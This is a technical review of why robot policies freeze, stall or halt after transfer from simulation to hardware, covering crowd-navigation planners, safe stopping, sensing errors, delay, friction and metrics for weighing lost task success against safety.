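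When the scores were replaced with a signal that showed only whether a collision had occurred, the network treated too many situations as unsafe. The share of runs that reached the goal without a violation fell from 54% to 31% for a wheeled robot, and from 45% to 25% for an arm reaching past an obstacle. The safety cost fell by more than half in both tasks, so the caution prevented some harm. Success fell only slightly in a third task and rose from 49% to 60% in a fourth, which involved fetching objects.

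In another comparison, Tayal and Nambi kept the graded scores but applied a safety penalty throughout training, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier. The wheeled robot then succeeded less often than with the original method, at a rate of 33%, and its safety cost was slightly higher. They name tests on physical robots as the next step.

### Stopping while holding something

A robot can also cause harm by stopping partway through a task. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation. They let an ordinary model begin a task, then gave control to a version trained not to do that task. The forbidden tasks were everyday ones, such as placing a wine bottle on a rack.

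A badly executed refusal can be more dangerous than finishing the task if the robot is already holding a bottle. Some versions of the model that didn't do the forbidden task when started from the beginning completed it when they took over midway. Others left it unfinished but dropped the object. One training method discouraged the forbidden movements while the model kept practicing permitted tasks. The robot then finished the forbidden task in 12% of runs, but drops and other physical incidents occurred in 27.5%, compared with 12% for the original model, which carried out the task.

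Training the robot to return to its resting position, as in *HazardArena*, reduced the incident rate to 4%. Liu and colleagues instead trained it to hold its arm still and leave its gripper as it was. With this training, it finished the forbidden task in 1.3% of runs, with no recorded incidents.

This safety training method worked only when the training also included permitted tasks. When Liu and colleagues left those out, success on permitted tasks fell to zero in both task groups they checked, presumably because the robot had learned to hold still whatever the instruction. With permitted tasks included, success was 97% in one group and 93% in the other, compared with 99% and 94% for the original vision-language-action model.

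Holding still is sometimes the wrong response. Liu and colleagues point out that a robot with an unstable object may need to put it down, and one already in contact with something may need to back away. They used only tasks in which a scripted hold prevented both the forbidden outcome and any physical incident. The stop command that Chen and colleagues designed for their judge can include opening the gripper, which would drop anything the arm was carrying. Before adding such a stop to a physical robot, a developer should check what it would do at each stage of the task.

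## Freezing among pedestrians and in field trials

Pedestrians move around a robot and respond to it, unlike the boxes and mugs in most of the tests so far. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, traced the freezing robot problem to planners that rate every way forward as unsafe once a crowd becomes complex enough. The robot then stops or makes needless evasive moves. These planners were built by hand, not trained in simulation, so a robot can freeze this way without a reality gap.

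### Why the planner finds no safe path

A conventional planner predicts where each pedestrian will walk, then looks for a path between them. The predictions become less certain further ahead. If the robot knows a pedestrian's velocity to within 0.3 m/s, its prediction may be off by 1.5 m after five seconds and by 3 m after ten. With a dozen people in a room, the area where somebody might be soon grows to cover the whole floor.

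Trautman's doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), reviews several projects that tried to prevent freezing by reducing or capping the uncertainty in predictions of pedestrians' movements. This works in sparse crowds, but Trautman and Krause concluded that uncertainty has little to do with freezing. Suppose a row of people walks toward the robot shoulder to shoulder, and the planner knows exactly where each of them would go if the robot weren't there. It still finds no gap, so the robot has to go around the whole row, or stop if the corridor is too narrow. Real pedestrians would usually shift aside and let the robot through.

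The remedy is to predict the robot and the people together. For each of them, the method starts with a *Gaussian process*, which here is a probability distribution over whole paths. It then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for every pair of walkers at every moment:

1 − α exp(−d / 2h²)

The distance between the two walkers is d, α (between 0 and 1) sets the strength of the effect, and h sets its range. When the walkers are far apart, the factor is close to 1. When they would be in the same spot, it is 1 − α, so α = 0.99 makes that combination a hundred times less likely. The robot takes the first step of its own path in the most probable combination, then recalculates with new observations. A combination in which everyone shifts a little is often more probable than one in which the robot alone makes a long detour, so the robot can head for a gap that hasn't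 opened yet.

### Trials in a university cafeteria

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013) tested this at lunchtime in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. A wheeled Pioneer 3-DX robot had to cross 6 m of floor at no more than 0.3 m/s. They recorded 488 runs over about three months, using four planners and human remote control. If the robot came within a meter of a person or wall and a collision seemed imminent, an operator stopped it and the run counted as unsafe.

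| Control method | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prediction for each person | 126 | 80 (63%) |
| Joint prediction, one destination per person | 89 | 25 (28%) |
| Joint prediction, several possible destinations | 108 | 21 (19%) |
| Braking only | 80 | None, by design |
| Human remote control | 85 | None, by design |

The planner with separate predictions often tried to creep along the walls, where the robot didn't steer precisely enough to avoid a collision. Trautman and colleagues count this as a form of the freezing robot problem, because it was an extreme detour around people who might have let the robot through. When this planner finished a run, it was reasonably fast, mostly because the crowd happened to leave an opening. The times of completed runs alone therefore don't reveal the problem.

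The braking planner could only drive straight ahead. About ten times a second, it chose the highest speed at which the estimated chance of a collision was no more than 30%. Above 0.55 people per square meter, the robot froze in place until the crowd thinned. Human operators got the same robot through denser crowds, so there was often a safe way through, though not necessarily for a planner that couldn't steer.

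The best joint planner was nearly as fast as the human operators at most densities, but it was unsafe in a fifth of its runs. The braking planner had no unsafe runs, so a developer who can't accept close encounters might still prefer it, even though it waits.

The gap between 63% and 19% also overstates the benefit of joint prediction, because the joint planner ran less often in dense crowds. It made only 21 of its 108 runs at densities of roughly 0.55 or more, compared with 58 of 126 for the planner with separate predictions. If the joint planner had run at the same mix of densities and kept its own failure rate at each, it would have been unsafe in about 32% of runs, which is half the other planner's rate instead of a third. The estimate is rough because some densities had only two or three runs. In the most crowded conditions, all five of the joint planner's runs were unsafe.

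The results also depend on the operator's judgment, because Trautman, who had developed the joint planners, decided when to stop the robot in every run. Trautman also walked within a few meters of the robot, which probably affected how people behaved. The researchers recorded only 488 of the roughly 800 runs they attempted.

People also had to notice the robot before they could make room for it. The first version, with a camera on a single pole, was nearly invisible in crowds above 0.3 people per square meter, so the researchers gave it the bulk of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. They also kept it turning on the spot when its way was blocked, because people find a motionless robot hard to interpret. One diner kept stepping in front of it as it turned, which the researchers called the "robot dance". Some of the cooperation may have depended on the robot's appearance and movement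 as well as on its predictions.

### Pacing mismatch

Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024) argue in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* that roboticists associate freezing too closely with packed crowds and complete stops. A robot can also be too hesitant, or too pushy, beside a single person. They call the broader problem *human robot pacing mismatch*, in which the robot misjudges how willing a person is to make room and moves poorly as a result.

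In a calculated example, a robot and a pedestrian approach a door from opposite sides, and the door is wide enough for both. If the robot predicts the pedestrian's path first, it assumes the person will walk straight through without giving way, and it dodges unnecessarily. If it plans both paths together but assumes the person is as flexible at the door as in open space, it expects the person to slow down and then rush through, and plans a similarly aggressive path for itself. The two pass smoothly when the model lets both parties' flexibility change from moment to moment. The example suggests that joint prediction alone may not be enough, but it involved no real robot or pedestrian and can't show how common the problem is.

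Sun and colleagues also cite two figures from the cafeteria runs, which describe different planners. They write that performance was three times worse at 0.2 to 0.55 people per square meter, while literal freezing began only at 0.55. Because the planners differ, the figures don't show a single robot deteriorating long before it stops, as the wording suggests.

The threefold figure comes from *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2015), the journal version of the trials. It compares how often the planner with separate predictions and the best joint planner behaved unsafely across all densities. The 0.55 is the density at which the braking planner stopped. The published counts also show a similar gap in the range Sun and colleagues name. At the densities below about 0.55 where any runs were unsafe, the planner with separate predictions was unsafe in 29 of 57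 runs and the joint planner in 10 of 71. But these counts measure safety and give little information about slowness.

The braking planner's travel times are better evidence for their argument. The time to cross the cafeteria rose roughly in proportion to the crowd's density with the other planners and with human control, but it rose faster with the braking planner. Caution was therefore already slowing the robot before it stopped completely.

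### Do learned policies freeze?

Pérez-D'Arpino, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Navigation in Constrained Pedestrian Environments using Reinforcement Learning*, used simulation to compare a learned policy with the standard planner in ROS, a widely used set of robot software. The robot had 125 seconds to reach a goal in an indoor layout with 4 to 16 pedestrians. The researchers had checked earlier that such a network could drive their real robot smoothly, but they report no trials among real people.

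| Pedestrians | Learned policy: collisions | Learned policy: timeouts | Standard planner: collisions | Standard planner: timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 0% | 2.5% | 7.0% |
| 6 | 4.5% | 0% | 3.5% | 19.0% |
| 8 | 11.5% | 0% | 3.0% | 23.0% |
| 12 | 12.0% | 0% | 2.7% | 25.7% |
| 16 | 19.5% | 0% | 2.7% | 35.0% |

The standard planner repeatedly failed to find a path, and the robot waited while it tried again. The learned policy kept the robot moving and reached the goal in 80.5% of runs with 16 pedestrians, compared with 62% for the standard planner. But it collided about seven times as often. In a separate test in the same layout, the learned policy timed out in 0.5% of runs, so it still stalled occasionally.

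The reward explains much of this. The policy earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 point for a collision and 0.001 points at every time step. With 16 pedestrians, its successes and collisions gave it an average of 0.805 − 0.195 = 0.61 points before the time penalty, while a robot that stood still would have ended below zero. At this collision rate, standing still would score higher only if the collision penalty exceeded about four points. A developer who raised the penalty that far, as one might for a heavy robot in a hospital, could get a learned policy that freezes.

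The simulated pedestrians may also have made the task too easy. ORCA, the method that controlled them, makes each pedestrian share responsibility for avoiding the robot. Trautman had tried to steer the cafeteria robot with a closely related method and found it unsafe even with one person nearby. The tracking data were noisy, and people didn't choose their velocities the way the method assumes. A policy trained among ORCA pedestrians may therefore depend on more room than real people give it.

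On hardware, that error would cause collisions before it caused freezing. Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues point out that a real robot could have a separate safety stop based on its sensors. The stop would prevent some collisions, but if people then stayed where they were, the robot might wait much as it does with the standard planner.

### Keeping robots out of places where they freeze

*Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Ou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 works, reports that planners trained with reinforcement learning often stop or become overly conservative in crowds because most available actions look risky.

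Frozone, a method from 2020, tries to prevent freezing before it starts. According to Shen and colleagues, it predicts where pedestrians will walk and marks a zone in which the robot would probably freeze or get in people's way. It then adjusts the velocity chosen by a learned policy to steer the robot around that zone. The robot loses a little progress early but avoids a longer stall later, much as *Shield-Loco*'s filter made smaller corrections when it looked further ahead.

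Several other methods change the reward. Some weigh the risk of collision against progress instead of avoiding it no matter how much progress is lost. Others penalize velocities that would lead to a collision if everyone kept moving as they are now, which encourages the robot to steer away early instead of braking late.

Two methods from 2025 address the problem through planning. In one, robots in a building share their expected arrival times at hallways, and a congestion predictor helps each robot decide when to enter. The other, Safe Lattice Planner, looks for a complete safe path to the goal. If there is none, the robot follows a safe partial path that brings it closer. This could have helped in the 2020 simulations, where the standard planner left the robot waiting when it failed to find a path.

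The survey explains how these methods work but doesn't compare how often physical robots freeze with and without them. According to the survey, the methods depend on reliable predictions of people's movements. If Frozone's predictions were wrong, for example, the robot could make detours around zones where it would never have frozen.

A robot can also fail in a crowd by getting lost. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, observe that people may block so much of a robot's view that it loses track of its own position. A less cautious planner wouldn't help the robot recover its position.

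### When waiting is the right choice

A robot that stands still behind a person may be right to wait. *OSCAR* (Sahak, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot that travels along a network of known routes and sometimes finds one blocked. The robot can wait, or turn back and take another route. The best choice depends on how long that type of obstacle usually stays, which the robot learns from experience.

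Suppose the direct route takes 20 seconds once it is clear, and the detour takes 80. If there is an 80% chance that a person will move after ten seconds, waiting ten seconds before giving up takes 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 90 = 42 seconds on average, so the robot should wait. If the obstacle is a chair with a 10% chance of moving, the same wait takes 84 seconds on average, so the robot should leave at once. OSCAR calculates the expected total time for many possible waiting times and picks the waiting time with the lowest total.

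In simulation, a robot that always waited needed 218 seconds to reach its goal, and one that always turned back needed 265. A robot using OSCAR needed 161, close to the 159 needed by a version that knew the true statistics. The OSCAR robot stood still for 122 of its 161 seconds, so an observer would probably have called it over-cautious, although its time was close to the best achievable.

Sahak and colleagues also ran OSCAR on a physical robot in a university atrium for 50 trips. Trip time fell as the robot gained experience and settled at about 200 seconds, less than when it always waited. The robot learned to wait for people and mostly to turn back at plastic tubes. The researchers staged the obstacles and chose how long each type would stay, so the trial shows that the method works on hardware, but not how often a robot meets such blockages in ordinary use.

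### What field observation can't separate

Records of stalls by robots in everyday use are valuable because these robots encounter situations that no experimenter would think to stage. But it is much harder to tell from these records than from an experiment whether caution caused a stall.

In the BARN Challenge, a navigation competition, teams tune their software in simulation and then run it on a physical robot. An entry that is quick in simulation but hesitant on the real course has failed to transfer. However, each team uses its own planner and settings, so it's impossible to tell from the rankings whether a slow entry was held back by excessive caution, a low speed limit or poor sensing.

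Logs from long deployments are also incomplete when people help the robot. If an operator pushes a stalled robot free after 30 seconds, the log gives only a minimum for how long the stall would have lasted. OSCAR's data have the same gap whenever the robot leaves before an obstacle moves. In one simulation where obstacles took an average of 246 seconds to clear, Sahak and colleagues' method estimated 241 seconds when it used these incomplete observations and 206 when it discarded them. A company that counted only the stalls its robots resolved by themselves would likewise underestimate how long stalls last.

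The number of rescues also depends on the operators. One may let the robot wait for a minute while another steps in after ten seconds, so a change of staff could look like a change in the robot. Operators may also lower the speed limit after a near miss in the same week that engineers update the software. If the robot then stalls more often, engineers can't tell from the log whether the cause was the speed limit, the software or a busier building.

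## Stalls caused by sensing, delay, friction and protective stops

To work out why a robot stopped, a developer needs a log of what the sensors detected, what the policy commanded and how the joints moved, as well as where and when the robot stopped. If the final command called for motion but the joints stayed still, the cause is a problem with the motors or the communication between computers, or a protective stop. If the policy commanded no motion, the developer should check the sensor data for errors. Learned caution is the likely explanation only if the data was accurate.

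### An object hidden from the camera

In *SLIM*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy in simulation to follow instructions such as dropping a blue cube into a green basket. They ran it zero-shot on a Unitree Go1 with an arm on its back and a single camera on the arm's wrist. The robot completed 78.3% of 60 trials within the 90-second limit. An expert human operator who saw only the same camera images completed 75% and took about one and a half times as long, so the robot was not generally over-cautious.

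In a few failed trials, the gripper held only the top of the cube, and its fingers hid the cube from the camera. The robot carried the cube to the basket and then hovered there without letting go, probably because the policy had learned to open the gripper when the images showed the cube above the basket.

A developer could test this explanation by checking whether the cube was missing from the policy's map at the moment of the stall. The policy makes such a map from each image before it chooses an action, labelling the robot, the cube and the basket. If the robot also released the cube once someone moved it into view, that would confirm the explanation.

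The arm could also stop short of the cube for a reason unrelated to caution. Zhang and colleagues trained one version without random disturbances to the object, the arm's mounting or the arm's commands. In simulation, the robot nearly always stopped at the same distance from the cube, so the policy learned only one reach. When the real robot stopped slightly farther away, the gripper moved toward the cube without touching it. This version grasped the cube in 53% of trials, compared with 97% for the full method, though the rate varied widely between three training runs. Narrowing the randomization is a common remedy for caution, but it would be a poor choice here.

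### Obstacles that aren't there

Many mobile robots measure distances with *lidar*, which sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. *Hybrid Aerial-Ground Vehicle Autonomy in GPS-denied Environments* (2024) describes a tunnel test in which dust looked like a wall in the lidar data. The vehicle kept trying to avoid it, and its planner evaluated only sideways maneuvers although the way ahead was clear. The dust stayed a constant distance ahead of the vehicle. This offers a simple check, because a real wall gets closer as the robot drives toward it. The remedy was a filter that used the variance of the lidar points to separate dust from solid surfaces.

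In one run in *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2025), a real robot swerved because its lidar had registered a few points where there was no object, perhaps due to dust or a software fault. The paper suggests ignoring obstacles made up of too few points, or those that vanish between one scan and the next. Waiting for a second scan would delay the robot's reaction to a real obstacle by at most 10 milliseconds.

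In other cases the object is real, but the robot could safely push through it. Sathyamoorthy, Weerakoon and colleagues (2023), in *Using Lidar Intensity for Robot Navigation*, explain that lidar registers tall grass and bead curtains as solid, which makes robots freeze or swing back and forth in front of them. Their method tells solid objects from thin ones by the strength of the reflection, which is usually higher for solid objects. They tested it on a Turtlebot and a Boston Dynamics Spot. Among trees and tall grass, the comparison methods either froze or hit something solid. Glass also reflects weakly, and a robot that ignored weak reflections might run into a glass wall, so they added a separate test for it.

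Safety margins can make these errors worse. Planners usually *inflate* obstacles, enlarging them on the map by about the robot's radius. Suppose a robot 50 cm wide has to pass through an 80 cm gap. After inflation, its center has 30 cm of room. If sensing errors thicken the obstacle on each side by 15 cm, the gap closes.

*Bootstrap Perception Under Hardware Depth Failure for Indoor Robot Navigation* (2026) traced the false obstacles on a real robot's map of a corridor with glass doors and a polished floor. About half came from a network that estimated depth from camera images and marked free space as occupied. Another 18% appeared when the planner inflated cells that were already wrongly marked as occupied. A developer should therefore check the map before inflation. If it already contains false obstacles, a smaller inflation margin might get the robot moving but would also bring it closer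 to real walls.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, measured how badly false obstacles can stall a search. Simulated robots searched unfamiliar buildings for an object. An existing system, VLFM, explores by heading for *frontiers*, the boundaries between mapped free space and unknown space. It succeeded in 68.2% of runs with a depth sensor but in only 10.8% with depth estimated from camera images, even though the estimates were off by only about 10% on average. The depth estimates placed the same wall at slightly different distances from different viewpoints, so the wall grew thicker on the map until it blocked passages. With no frontier left to visit, VLFM ended the search, so it could not view the area from new angles and correct its map.

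Huang and colleagues found the cause by building maps from sensor depth and estimated depth at identical camera positions. In one example, the sensor's map had nine frontiers and the estimated map had none. They then made two changes without improving the depth estimates. They limited how much evidence for an obstacle each map cell could accumulate, so that two consecutive views of free space would clear the cell however often the robot had seen an obstacle there. They also let the robot revisit mapped areas when it ran out of frontiers. VLFM's success rate rose to 61.7%.

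A real sensor can also have a shorter usable range than the simulated one. In *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026), a Spot robot searched real rooms using a depth camera with a usable range of about 3 m, so its first map was 6 m across, compared with 10 m in simulation. The robot quickly ran out of nearby frontiers and kept switching between goals. When the next frontier was in another hallway, it had to walk back over known ground. The long hallways contributed to timeouts. Limiting the simulated camera to 3 m would show whether the shorter range alone causes the switching.

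Robots can also get stuck on obstacles missing from their maps. *Mapless, Stabilizing, and Anti-Stuck Flipper Control for Articulated Tracked Robots* (2026) describes a tracked robot facing a log hidden in tall grass. Its map showed the top of the grass but not the log. The controller mistook the gap around the log for a drop and lowered the front flippers, which slid under the log and trapped the robot. A controller that didn't use the map drove the robot over the log. In another test, over a pallet, the map's error peaked at five times its value in simulation, so a map's good performance in simulation is weak evidence that it will work on the robot.

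### Late commands

Aljalbout and colleagues list freezing, slowdown and jerky fallback movements as possible symptoms of communication delay. The routine that slows a robot to a stop when messages go missing can produce all three. Suppose a motor controller starts braking whenever it has waited 100 milliseconds for a command. The policy usually takes 50 milliseconds to send one, but every few steps a late camera image stretches this to 150. The robot repeatedly brakes and restarts, so it looks hesitant even though every command is to keep moving.

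The survey presents these as symptoms to look out for but doesn't measure how often they occur. Delay can also make a robot fail outright, as it did with some of the Laikago's policies.

To find out whether delay is responsible, a developer can use a single clock to record when each command leaves the policy and when it reaches the motors. If the pauses coincide with gaps between commands, the developer can add those gaps and the robot's braking routine to the simulator. If the simulated robot then hesitates in the same way, that confirms the diagnosis. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend matching the control rates, filters and safety checks in simulation to those on the robot, since even small differences can change its behavior.

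### Commands too weak to overcome friction

A joint at rest stays still until the motor's torque exceeds the joint's *static friction*. Many policies command joint positions, and a controller turns each command into a torque that grows with the distance between the joint and its target. A command to move a short distance may therefore produce no movement. Motor electronics can also round small commands, which creates a *dead zone* near zero speed.

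*Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that static friction in the lower leg joints was 0.13% of maximum torque on a Go1 and 0.98% on Saturn Lite, a 32 kg six-legged robot from Lenovo. Much of the difference came from Saturn Lite's waterproofing, since removing the seals cut the friction by 70%.

Even friction of 0.98% can matter for small movements. If the controller adds 20 newton-meters of torque per radian of error, a Saturn Lite joint with this much friction stays still until its target is about 1.3 degrees away, while a Go1 joint starts to move at 0.14 degrees.

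The Saturn Lite robot fell on hardware because its policy was trained with ordinary randomization, which left out static friction. The policy could walk backward on flat ground but fell when it walked forward. The fault appeared only on the real robot, and the same policy had performed best of the three compared in a second simulator.

When Hu and colleagues added the measured friction to the simulator, the robot stood still during training. They think the friction filtered out the policy's erratic commands at the start of training, so it never discovered how to walk. Morgenstein and colleagues described a similar difficulty with realistic torque limits. Gradually adding the measured friction produced a policy that shook so badly on hardware that the robot struggled to stand.

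Randomizing the friction from zero to 1.2 times its measured value worked better. Some simulated robots then had almost no friction, which made walking easier to learn. With the resulting policy, the real robot walked steadily and climbed stairs. The paper gives no success counts, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between falling over and climbing stairs.

Oiu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Video2Sim2Real*, report a case closer to a stall. They trained several policies in simulation for a robot arm with a LEAP hand. One policy, which had learned by imitating successful simulated movements, failed all five trials of pushing a book. Its commands were too small to move the book effectively. The researchers suggest that the book's weight and friction, probably against the table, contributed. Another policy, which adjusted only the fingers while the arm followed a planned path,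 succeeded in all five trials, so the arm and hand were strong enough.

To check joint friction, a developer can send one joint a slowly growing command, note when the joint first moves, and repeat the test in the simulator. For the book, the developer could replay the failed commands in simulation. If the simulated book slides and the real one doesn't, the simulator makes the book too easy to slide.

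### Stops triggered by rough movement

A robot may halt because its movements were too rough. Oiu and colleagues trained a policy by reinforcement learning to control the arm and fingers together. Their learned policies behaved safely in simulation, but on hardware this one succeeded in only one of 33 trials. The arm moved abruptly and hit the table or nearby objects, and a finger joint broke during one trial. They report "frequent safety stops" but don't specify whether a person or the robot's software triggered them. Their full method, in which one network places the hand and another makes small finger corrections, succeeded in 67 of 70 trials.

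In *Comparing Task Simplifications to Learn Closed-Loop Object Picking Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Breyer, Furrer and colleagues (2018) trained policies in simulation to pick up objects, then used them to control an ABB YuMi arm with a depth camera on its wrist. They counted a trial as a failure whenever the arm stopped, for example because the torque on a joint was too high. The table shows success rates, with 40 trials per task on the robot.

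| Training method | One object, simulation | One object, robot | Clutter, simulation | Clutter, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually harder tasks, extra reward for lifting | 94% | 85% | 98% | 78% |
| Gradually harder tasks, reward only for success | 96% | 75% | 91% | 58% |
| Pre-trained on a simpler task | 90% | 90% | 98% | 70% |

Success in clutter was 20 to 33 percentage points lower on the robot than in simulation. Breyer and colleagues attribute part of this drop to collisions that activated safety mechanisms while the gripper was among the objects. They also saw weak grasps that held in simulation but failed on the robot, and fingers that closed too early because of noise in the depth images. They don't count the failures from each cause, so the table doesn't show how many were halts.

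People also stop robots. In the Spot search trials, the success rate was 45.5%, or 50.8% excluding seven trials that ended in an emergency stop or in an off-limits area. Some of the stops happened because the robot's collision detection didn't react to a glass wall, so an operator had to stop the robot before it reached the wall. If a log showed only that the robot had halted near a wall, these stops would look like excessive caution, even though the robot had failed to react to the wall.

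A useful record of a protective stop includes who or what triggered it and the robot's speed and joint torques just beforehand. A sudden jump in torque suggests a collision or rough movement. If the robot was moving very slowly well before the stop, caution is a more plausible cause.

### Why a looser safety constraint wouldn't help

Saturn Lite's falls, the Spot's switching between goals and the jerky arm are transfer failures, because each arose from a difference between simulation and hardware. So is the part of the YuMi's drop in success caused by safety stops its simulator lacked. Problems caused by delay also count when the simulator leaves the delay out. VLFM's abandoned searches and Saturn Lite's refusal to move in training are not transfer failures, because they happened in simulation. The hovering gripper is harder to classify, since fingers can hide a cube in simulation too, and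 Zhang and colleagues don't report whether this happened. Dust and grass can stop a robot whose planner was never trained in simulation.

Loosening a safety constraint does not fix stalls caused by dust in a lidar scan, late commands or joint friction. A less cautious policy might push hard enough to move a stuck book, but it would also push harder in situations where the simulator was accurate.

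Loosening the constraint could make protective stops more frequent. Breyer and colleagues found that a policy pre-trained on a simpler task avoided these stops better than one trained on gradually harder tasks with reward only for success. They believe this is because the pre-trained policy got no reward in the simpler task if it collided. That policy also succeeded more often on the real arm, both with one object and in clutter. The two policies differed in other ways, but the result suggests that an arm that keeps halting may need to learn to be more cautious about collisions.

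## Measuring lost task success and telling a margin from a failure

A developer who has ruled out dust, delay and friction still has to find out how much the robot's caution reduces task success, and whether it prevents enough harm to justify the loss. Different measures can lead to opposite conclusions.

### An invented comparison

Suppose two policies each run 100 trials on the same robot, with a limit of 60 seconds per trial. Policy A, the cautious one, succeeds 70 times, collides twice and times out 28 times. Policy B succeeds 80 times, collides 18 times and times out twice. Successful trials average 40 seconds for A and 25 seconds for B, and a trial that ends in a collision lasts 20 seconds.

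| Measure (invented data) | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 70% | 80% | B |
| Collision rate | 2% | 18% | A |
| Timeout rate | 28% | 2% | B |
| Successes per hour, with instant resets | 56 | 116 | B |
| Successes per hour, with ten minutes lost per collision | 44 | 22 | A |
| Human interventions, if people help after every failure | 30 | 20 | B |
| Human interventions, if people help only after collisions | 2 | 18 | A |
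| Average successes before the first failure of any kind | 2.3 | 4.0 | B |
| Average successes before the first collision | 35 | 4.4 | A |

The choice between A and B depends on how serious a collision is. A has ten fewer successes than B but 16 fewer collisions, so if each success earns one point, A scores higher when each collision loses more than 0.625 points. If each timeout also loses half a point, perhaps because somebody has to fetch the robot, that threshold rises to about 1.44 points. B completes more tasks per hour unless each collision takes about three minutes or more to clear up.

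### What each measure leaves out

The success rate counts A's timeouts and B's collisions equally as failures, although the collisions are far more likely to hurt somebody. The collision rate doesn't count timeouts, so a robot that never moves has a perfect one. The timeout rate comes closest to measuring over-caution, but it depends on the time limit and also includes robots that are lost or unable to do the task. Rerunning the timed-out trials with twice the time helps distinguish slow robots from frozen ones, since only the slow ones will finish many of them.

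Completion times can mislead when they include failures. Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, ran five policies on a low-cost robot arm, with tasks such as putting objects into a bin or placing one object next to another. Two of the policies, the vision-language-action models GR00T N1.7 and Galaxea 0.5, had the same median time of 38 seconds per trial, but GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 24% of its trials and Galaxea 0.5 in 53%. Each trial was timed until the robot stopped, whether or not it had succeeded, so a trial that failed early looks fast.

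It also matters which time counts toward the time limit. Another of the five was an agent in which a large language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, writes code to move the arm and leaves the grasping to Galaxea 0.5. The arm repeatedly stands still while the language model computes, but this waiting doesn't count toward the limit of 30 or 75 seconds, so it can't cause a timeout. The agent had the highest success rate, 64%, but its median trial took 197 seconds.

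The number of human interventions depends on when people decide to step in, so researchers should set a rule for intervening before the trials. The number of tasks a robot completes before its first failure reflects both speed and reliability. Time to first failure doesn't capture speed, because a robot hand that froze with the object in its grip would have the longest possible time to its first drop. Chuang and colleagues usefully report both the time and the number of goals reached before the first drop. With the filter, their hand never dropped the lightbulb during the 500-second runs, so its average time of 500 seconds is only a minimum.

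*Path efficiency* is usually calculated as the shortest distance to the goal divided by the distance the robot traveled, with failed trials scoring zero. Detours lower the score but waiting does not, so a robot that stands still for a minute and then drives straight to its goal gets a perfect 1.

### When transfer changes the driving but not the success

In *NeuronsGym*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) measured path efficiency together with average speed and the share of the distance a robot travels without touching anything. They prefer this share to a count of collisions because a robot that slides along a wall for several meters may register only one collision. However, a robot that freezes after a short drive without contact still scores 100% on this measure.

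They trained navigation policies in simulation for the RoboMaster EP, a small wheeled robot, and tested them in a matching arena of 5 by 8 m. The robot had to approach five blocks in order, coming within 1 m of each and turning toward it. The tests covered five training methods at three levels of difficulty. In all 15 combinations, the robot reached every block both in simulation and on hardware, but it drove differently:

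| Average over the 15 combinations | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks reached | 100% | 100% |
| Path efficiency | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Distance traveled without contact | 77% | 65% |
| Speed | 1.01 m/s | 0.92 m/s |

With only two runs per combination, a policy that misses one block in ten would still have about a one-in-three chance of a perfect success rate. In a separate test with 20 runs, the success rate of policies trained without simulated lidar errors fell to between 85% and 90% on hardware.

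The real robot was 9% slower and touched obstacles over more of its route. A more cautious robot should have touched them less, so the slowdown looks more like a loss of control. Some of it may have come from scraping along the obstacles. A developer who saw only the speed might have mistaken it for caution and reduced the collision penalty, which would probably have led to more contact.

At all three levels, the policy trained with ordinary domain randomization was slightly faster than the one trained without it, both in simulation and on the robot, and it touched fewer obstacles on the robot. Randomization slowed the Laikago's trot, but there is no sign that it slowed this robot.

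### Success and safe success

A robot can complete its task and still do damage on the way. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked simulated runs of existing vision-language-action models against safety rules. For example, the robot must not press on furniture with more than 200 newtons, move a bystander object by more than 5 mm, or tilt an object it is carrying by more than 15 degrees. Each rule applies only where the task permits it, so the tilt rule is dropped when the robot has to slide a bottle into a wine rack.

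Fifteen models completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks, yet each broke at least one rule in 18–28% of its runs. In a set of kitchen tasks, models broke a rule in 38–56% of their successful runs, depending on the model. Fan and colleagues also saw runs that succeeded but were unsafe in a small test on a real arm.

Each violation also gets a severity score, which rises from 0 at the limit to a maximum of 1 at twice the limit. With a limit of 200 newtons, a push of 201 newtons scores 0.005 and one of 500 newtons scores 1, although both count as one violation. Without this score, a policy that brushes against furniture looks as dangerous as one that slams into it, and a developer may make it more cautious than it needs to be.

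Counting only safe successes can reverse a ranking. Suppose policy B knocked something over in 15 of its 80 successes, while policy A did no damage in its 70. A would then have 70 safe successes and B only 65.

Over-caution could appear in runs where the robot neither succeeded nor broke a rule, and we can estimate the share of such runs from the published rates. OpenVLA-7B broke a rule in 22.6% of its tabletop runs. It succeeded despite breaking a rule in 10.8% of all runs, so it broke a rule and failed in 11.8%. Its success rate was 24.8 percentage points below another model's, so it failed in at least 24.8% of runs. At least 13% of its runs therefore ended in failure without a violation. The robot may have hesitated in some of these runs and missed the object in others, but we can't tell which from the rates.

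OpenVLA-7B also had the lowest rate of unsafe successes of the 18 models tested on the tabletop tasks. Fan and colleagues explain that many of its unsafe runs failed, so they didn't count as unsafe successes. A model can therefore have a low rate of unsafe success because it often fails at the task, as easily as because it acts safely.

### Matched trials in simulation and on the robot

To find out whether timeouts come from transfer, a developer can run the same policy on the same layouts in simulation. If policy A times out in five of 100 matched simulated trials, at least 23 of its 28 hardware timeouts appeared in transfer. The number is 23 if A also timed out on those five layouts on the robot, and it rises to 28 if A completed all five there. To find the exact number, the developer needs a record of both results for each layout.

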